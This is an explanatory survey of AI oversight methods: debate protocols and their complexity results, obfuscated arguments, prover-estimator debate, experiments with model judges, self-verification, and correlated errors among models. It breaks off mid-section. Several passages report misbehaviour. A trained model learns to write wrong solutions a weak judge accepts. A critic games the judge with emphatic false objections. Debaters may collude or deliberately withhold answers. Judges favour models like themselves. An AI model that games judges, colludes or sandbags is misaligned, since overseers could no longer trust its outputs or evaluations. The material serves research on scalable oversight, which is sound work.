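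Signatures would also let the verifier establish whether the number of misleading passages is even or odd, because a prover that cannot forge the lawyer's signature cannot reverse even one answer. The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe. An AI also cannot substitute its own predictions for the lawyer's answers, so the lawyer has to judge all 1,000 passages and sign each answer. Signed answers therefore suit databases and laboratory instruments better than human experts, whose time is usually scarce.

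## Debate: using a second AI as the check on the first

Signed answers take a lot of the lawyer's time, and spot checks work only on robust computations. If an overseer adds a second AI that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes, the lawyer may need to answer only one question.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models on a game of this kind:

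1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses.

The debates serve as training. Afterwards, a user can put a question to one of the models and skip the debate.

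Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob's last statement is true, without comparing beaches or weather. A debater who drops a line of argument loses, so each debate follows a single path through the possible arguments.

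### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. A full list would have about 10²⁸ entries, too many for any judge to read. Instead, Alice gives a total, then states how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number.

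There are six primes from 0 to 15. If Alice claims that there are seven, the debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 up to 7, then 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 up to 11, then 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 up to 13, then 1 | 14 and 15 |
| 14 and 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 challenges. The judge does one addition per challenge and then tests a single number, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. If Alice gives the right count every time, Bob cannot win.

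### DEBATE = PSPACE

Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. The same halving method proves it. An algorithm that uses m bits of memory, including whatever it needs to keep track of its place, has 2ᵐ possible memory settings. It must stop within 2ᵐ steps, because if a setting came up twice it would run forever.

Alice claims that the algorithm answers "yes", and she states what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, either the algorithm never gets from the start to her halfway point, or it never gets from there to "yes". Bob picks a false half, and Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this for about m rounds, until a single step remains, and the judge runs that step.

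Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who would win by trying every possible debate one at a time, with only enough memory for the current one. The problems debate can settle are therefore exactly those in PSPACE, written DEBATE = PSPACE.

This result relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE. If the last step in dispute is a question to the lawyer, the judge asks the lawyer. Unlike sum-check, a debate uses only questions that the original computation could ask.

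Debate can therefore settle whether the number of misleading passages in the contract is even or odd. Each challenge halves the passages in dispute, so ten challenges narrow 1,000 passages to one, and the lawyer answers a single question. Barbara and colleagues proved that a verifier with one prover would have to ask about most of the passages. However, Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, so he must be able to predict the lawyer's answers.

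Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide a debate without reading all of it. If a network of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

In debate with *cross-examination*, the judge saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. Like rewinding a single model, this commits the debater to a huge document that nobody writes down. Cross-examination extends debate to *NEXP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

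### An opponent of equal ability

Debate adds an outside check in the form of an opponent that gains by exposing errors. The judge can be far weaker than either debater, but the opponent can't be much weaker than the model it is checking. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater could get away with lies because its opponent couldn't expose them. Debate therefore still requires a capable checker, but it lets an overseer use an untrusted AI in that role.

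"AI Safety via Debate" gives as its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's theorem does not test this claim, because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find any false part of the other's argument. Real models have limited computing power, so the claim can fail for them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described trials in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question. Dishonest debaters often built arguments that both sides knew were wrong, although neither could find the mistake. This became known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

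The standard illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, and Alice splits the range he challenges in the same way each round, the chance that his range still contains a factor after a thousand rounds is about one in 10³⁰⁰. The judge ends up testing a number that does not divide RSA-2048, and Alice wins.

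Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because the honest side has a much shorter one. But Alice can argue for any false claim F in a way that hides the error. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues for A and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. She defends each in the same way, and after 20 rounds her argument has about a million parts, only one of them false. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters chose statements that sounded relevant, and the results looked much like honest arguments.

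The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long argument. But an honest Bob may have good reasons he can't explain, just as an experienced physicist may sense that an approach will go wrong without being able to justify that to a layperson.

According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*, which is like NP except that the verifier may also make random choices. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out in full, so debate loses most of the power implied by DEBATE = PSPACE.

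### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to accept this limit and make debate work well within it. The original theorem assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a game that needs only a polynomial amount of work from the honest debater. One debater, Alice, lays out the whole computation step by step, including the answers she expects from the human. Every step is small enough for the other debater, Bob, to check, so Alice can't hide a flaw. Bob stops her at the first false step, and the judge settles only that step.

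For the contract, Alice lists the 1,000 answers she expects from the lawyer. Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the lawyer needs to check only that passage.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and the 2018 game couldn't handle this randomness. A dishonest Alice could choose a series of steps that were each plausible but together almost impossible. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version with cross-examination, in which Alice states how likely each outcome is before it happens. If Bob objects, the judge consults the human several times and compares the results with her stated probability.

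The drawback is that Alice has to write everything out in steps that a human could judge. If she makes a large change to a program, she must document why each piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that an argument another AI could follow in a few steps may become far too long for any AI to write out this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

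Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments too long to write out. In their game, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
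3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. If these probabilities imply a different estimate from his earlier one, Alice gains if she named the direction of his error correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she got the direction right.

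Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible values of its smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none contains it. Bob answers that exactly one of the four claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be it. This agrees with his earlier estimate that the number is certainly not prime, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

Each claim now has a probability of 75%. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. If a human then judges the claim, she gains 0.25 if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, the claim she picks will be true three times out of four. Her average gain is therefore zero, and Bob has neutralised her argument by being honest about what he doesn't know.

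The main theorem generalises this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain from wrong answers close to zero, while using a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but over a billion for ten, so Alice must break her argument into only a few subclaims per round.

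To prove that such a Bob exists, the researchers start with one who considers every combination equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities so that her method no longer works, and they show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers, so training would have to find a good Bob by other means.

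An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these positive studies to remove the majority, so the conclusion is 4-stable, however many studies there are. The claim "all 1,000 passages are correct" is much less stable, with a ρ of 1,000, because a single error changes it.

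Stability also affects how much training the method needs. The number of debates needed before honesty has a detectable advantage grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ten rounds and four subclaims per round, an argument that survives the loss of any one subclaim has a ρ of 2 and needs about a thousand debates. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 4 and the number rises to about a million, no better than choosing subclaims at random.

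If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, since such subclaims tend to be unstable. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes several that affect the practical use of debate. Most real arguments have at least one unstable point. If someone misreads the question, all their later evidence is worthless. Evidence that looks independent may come from one source, which makes an argument seem more stable than it is. Another open problem is how to stop a debater from exploiting mistakes that people make consistently.

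Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with language models, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but they present the outcome as a failure of incentives.

### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge, a program like the oracle in Guan and colleagues' test, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance, accuracy was only 74.4%.

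In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with text. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and they could quote from it. With debate, language-model judges answered 76% of questions about the story correctly, and human judges 88%. Without any help, they answered 48% and 60% correctly. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, judges with debate did not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

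Debate can help a judge who lacks information by pointing to the right passage, since a genuine quotation is hard to dispute. But a judge who lacks skill can see all the evidence and still not know what it means. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that part of the earlier gains came from finding evidence. Overseers of highly capable AI will often lack skill, so the early successes are weaker evidence that debate will help them.

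Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see both the problem and the proposed solution. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, the judge also heard from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree. The table gives the change in a score that weights correct and wrong solutions equally.

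| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

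The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain these results on its own. Debate gave no benefit when Qwen3.5-35B outscored its judge by 13 points, but it helped a lot when Qwen3.5-122B outscored its judge by less than 9. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

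Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and right ones about as often, so their acceptance became better evidence that a solution was right. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known technologies. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate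 corrected many false beliefs, but participants were still not reliable, since guessing would have scored 50%.

Language models did less well as judges in the same study. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Groups of people whose votes were weighted by their confidence improved most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

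In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges tended to decide more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small. This fits the original idea of continuing a debate until it reaches something the judge can check.

### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of these experiments used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assigned the rewards without access to the correct answers. In one version, the judge read only a solution by one copy of the model, called Alice. In the other, it also read a critique by a second copy, called Bob.

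Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so it had helped train a model more accurate than itself. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for this.

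Bob also learned to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, report that he pointed out real mistakes but also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a length limit, Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

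Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. Their method works as long as false objections convince the judge less often than true ones.

### Shared errors and collusion

If Bob raises no objection, the judge cannot tell whether Alice made no mistake, Bob missed one, or Bob noticed one and kept quiet. The easiest way to give the debaters equal ability is to use two copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggest, but the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If both believe that 91 is prime, Alice will count it and Bob will not object, so the judge never learns that 91 is 7 × 13.

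Rewarding Bob for finding errors makes him look harder, which helps with mistakes he can recognise but not with false beliefs that both copies hold firmly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. That favours honesty when their beliefs are true, but it could favour the wrong side when both copies share a false one. A critic from a different model family would help to the extent that its errors differ.

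Two models could also collude by letting each other's lies pass. The zero-sum rule is meant to prevent this, since Bob loses reward whenever he lets Alice win with a lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the two could tell consistent lies.

The zero-sum rule works only on models that are trying to win. *How to Avoid Debate* gives this as one reason to look for protocols with a single prover. Brown-Cohen and Kenton agree that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models have any tendency to collude, and relying on the training to stop one from developing.

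Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of the problem by instructing the models to behave badly. Training still raised accuracy, and raised it more with debate than without. But an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than a goal that a model has acquired and is hiding. UK AISI also notes that a debater might deliberately withhold its best answers, so that training never reinforces them.

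## Language models that check their own answers and each other's

In a debate, the opponent has to be about as capable as the model it challenges, so this kind of check takes a lot of compute. *Self-verification*, in which a model judges whether its own output is correct without outside feedback, would take less. By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers this way.

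Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the reported improvement depended on access to the correct answers. They examined a procedure in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then uses the review to answer again. Some earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never reviewed an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Without it, two rounds of review lowered the original scores to 74.7% and 41.8%. GPT-4's mathematics score also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0%, as did Llama-2's, from 62.0% to 36.5%.

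The answer key only stopped models from replacing right answers and gave no hint about how to solve a problem. That still helps a great deal on multiple-choice questions, because a model that keeps changing its answer until it is right can get there by elimination. When GPT-3.5 had to decide without the key whether to change an answer, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Asking a model to look for problems may suggest that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, was less affected and ended with one to three fewer correct answers out of 200 mathematics problems, depending on the wording of the request.

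In one writing task, reviewing answers appeared to help because the request for a review spelled out requirements that the original question had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the question, the first answers scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%. They also tested three copies of GPT-3.5 that read and revised one another's answers. Researchers often call this debate too, although there is no judge and the copies aren't rewarded for exposing mistakes. The copies scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

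### GPT-4 against simple checking programs

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four types of puzzle whose answers a short program can check. The Game of 24 requires combining four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld asks for a plan to stack blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each type. In one setup it judged its own answers, and in the other a program checked them. In both, GPT-4 could try again until an answer was accepted, for up to 15 rounds.

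| Puzzle | First guess | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program checks 15 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt every time, with no mention of its earlier failures. It did about as well as when the prompt included them, so most of the benefit came from having many guesses and a sound checker. Detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87%.

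The program that checks colourings is a single loop that compares the colours at the two ends of each link. It can't colour a network or do anything else, yet it reliably checks a far more capable generator. GPT-4 was much worse at the same job. It accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (about 4%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (about 7%), so a pass was no evidence that a colouring was correct. In Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones.

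The Game of 24 result is more puzzling, because GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, which should have made it a useful checker. If it had made independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, until it accepted one, about 29% of the accepted answers would have been right. The actual figure was 3%. One likely reason is that the guesses were not independent, because each prompt included GPT-4's earlier criticisms, which were often mistaken. The acceptance rates were also measured on both easy and hard puzzles, while the main test used only hard ones.

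Both studies used models from 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often check their own steps without being asked.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering 3-SAT, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two levels of school mathematics, common sense, and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. All 37 attempted the problems, but most of the results on checking come from 21 of them. A verifier read a question and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the verifier itself, another model in its family, or a model in a different family.

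They measured the benefit of a check by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the earlier example, a solver was right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepted 90% of the solver's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Precision was therefore 73%, a gain of 13 points over the solver's accuracy. A verifier that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers leaves precision at 60%, so its gain is zero.

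The gain also depends on the solver. With the better of these two verifiers, a solver that is right 95% of the time would gain only about 2 points, because it has few errors to remove. A verifier that accepted all of this solver's answers would be right 95% of the time but produce no gain, which is why Lu and colleagues warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy.

Verifier gain is meant to predict how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The prediction holds only if the solver sometimes gets each problem right. A solver that always gets the same 60 of 100 problems right and the other 40 wrong would still score 60% after any number of attempts, even if the verifier's precision were 73%, because the verifier would eventually accept a wrong answer to each of the 40. In a test of 144 pairs of models, the predicted gains nevertheless tracked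 the actual ones, more closely when solvers had ten attempts than when they had three.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from one in a different family. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, so a language model that checks by reading depends on its own ability, unlike the colouring program. But better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. The gain from self-checking was close to zero in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study.

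### Why strong models gained least from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from a second check because they already check while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The count is a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything, but it fits another of their results. Training in reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models as solvers by 35.4 points on average, but lowered their gain from a separate self-check. If this explanation is right, the separate check adds little because self-checking during solving has already removed the errors it could find.

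There is also evidence that verifiers favor answers from models like themselves. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a model in the same family had written, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, both within and across families.

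These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of similarity between the verifier and the generator from the effect of how hard the mistakes are to spot. A strong model's own answers contain a few mistakes that are hard to spot, while the answers it checks from other families include many mistakes by weaker models, which are easier to catch and leave more room for improvement. A cleaner test would have Qwen3 and an equally capable model from another family check the same wrong answers by Qwen3. The family labels are also imperfect, because the study counts its "DeepSeek" models as a different family from Qwen2.5, even though they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further.

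Gains were also larger for Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics than for questions about common sense, science and society. Lu and colleagues explain that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A Sudoku puzzle, by contrast, comes with rules and starting numbers, which give the model something outside itself to check its answer against. For a factual question, the model has only its memory, which also produced the answer.

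Matrix multiplication was among the harder tasks to check, and Lu and colleagues write that there is no shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' test is a shortcut for large matrices, but these matrices had only four rows and columns, so one trial of the test would take up to 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for computing the product.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People can often recognise a name they could not recall, and language models show a similar difference. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a factual generation–verification gap and distinguishes it from the computational gap in problems like Sudoku and from an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it.

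To see how the factual gap arises, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight small models on sentences that stated them. The models could confirm the right cure before they could name it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly. The researchers also replaced some of the invented answers with new ones. Asked an open question, the models then gave only the new answer, but they confirmed both the old and the new one when asked about each.

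Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it checked one correct and one wrong score for the same game, it would therefore accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither.

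The small gains that Lu and colleagues found on factual questions don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two studies tested different things. Multiple-choice questions, which are common in tests of factual knowledge, show the solver the possible answers, so it can use recognition from the start. Also, Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because they are the answers that seemed most plausible to it. Some supplied errors were also harder to reject than others. When the researchers asked whether a song had held a certain place in the music charts, models were more likely to wrongly say yes if it had held that place a week earlier or later.

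In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. The probability a model gave to "true" served as its confidence. Phalod measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
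|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| Phi-2 | 75.9% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 46.3% | 49.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 52.5% | 36.3% |

Qwen-7B answered 60% of the science questions correctly. Of the half of its answers it was most confident in, 88% were correct, so its self-check would be useful for deciding when not to answer. The same check was much weaker on questions designed to expose common misconceptions, and TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This would be expected if a model can detect a mistake in its reasoning but not a false belief, though Phalod points out that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

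On the questions about misconceptions, the total probability that Qwen-7B had originally given its answer was a better guide, at 74.2%, than asking the model a second question to check that answer. It was also nearly as useful as this self-check for choosing which science questions to answer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If a model can't see its own false beliefs, the obvious remedy is to ask a different model. How much this helps depends on how often the two are wrong about the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap after allowing for chance:

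similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A simple version of the measure counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

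Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has established why this happens. If the trend continues, a second model will become a weaker check while people come to rely on it more.

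Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Earlier studies had found that language models acting as judges prefer their own text, a bias known as *self-preference*. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that resemble them, so leaving the judge out of a ranking, as some public rankings do, does not fully solve the problem. They had nine judges mark many models' written answers without using an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had put them in the wrong order.

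After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The control was needed because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. The remaining bias can arise without favouritism. A judge that shares an error with the model it is marking will mark that error as correct, whoever wrote it, so hiding the author's name would not cure the bias.

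### Liu's panel and its shared-error floor

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used agreement between models to check answers. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work. Liu then took 12 solutions by one of them, Qwen3-235B, and selected the one whose answer had the most support from the four models. The table compares this method with two that use Qwen3-235B alone, and with a perfect selector that finds a correct solution whenever there is one.

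| Benchmark | Problems | Model scores its own solutions | Most common of its answers | Panel | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The panel did best and self-scoring did worst. On AIME 2024, the panel's 20-point lead over the most common answer comes from six problems. Part of the lead may also reflect the ability of the three other models on the panel, which solved the problems themselves. To control for this, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated answers from a single member, averaged over all four members. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

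Liu suggests that strongly correlated errors explain this. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. Switching to a model from another developer reduced the correlation by less than a third compared with asking the same model again.

No method based on agreement can detect an error that every model makes. Liu calls the rate of such errors the *shared-error floor* and gives a formula for it. Let w be the models' average error rate, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor for four models is

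s⁴ × w × (wk + 1)/(k + 1) × (wk + 2)/(k + 2) × (wk + 3)/(k + 3)

The factor w is the chance that one model is wrong. Each fraction after it is the chance that the next model is wrong too, if all the previous ones were. The factor s⁴ is the chance that all four then give the same wrong answer.

Suppose that each model is wrong 20% of the time and that ρ is 0.5, so k is 1. The four chances are 20%, 60%, 73% and 80%, and multiplying them gives a 7.0% chance that all four models are wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 0.16%. If s is 0.5, the floor is 0.5⁴ × 7.0%, or 0.44%. Raising s to 0.9 makes the floor about ten times as high, at 4.6%. A panel can therefore work well on problems where all its members often fail, as long as they fail in different ways.

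The formula treats s as the same for every problem, which can make the floor look too low. Suppose all failing models give the same wrong answer on half the problems, and their wrong answers never match on the other half. The average s is still 0.5, but the floor is 3.5% instead of 0.44%. Such variation may be why the formula predicts a floor of 0.5% on OlympiadBench, where Liu measured 4.0%. The formula can also overestimate the floor. On a test with ten options per question, it predicts 41%, but the measured floor was 14.3%. Liu's refined version, which allows for several popular wrong answers, predicts 15.5% on that test but still only 2.2% on OlympiadBench.

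Some of the measured floors are based on very few cases. The panel made no unanimous errors on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, but the true rate could be as high as about 5%. On the 198 GPQA problems, six unanimous answers were marked wrong, two of them only because the grading program failed to recognise correct answers. In one of the genuine errors, all four models calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the answer key gave 3,536. The models had set up the problem the same way, so their agreement made the wrong answer look well supported.

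### A generator trained to examine its own proofs

The strongest evidence that a check does not need a separate agent comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a single model to write proofs and to find the faults in them. They built up this ability in stages:

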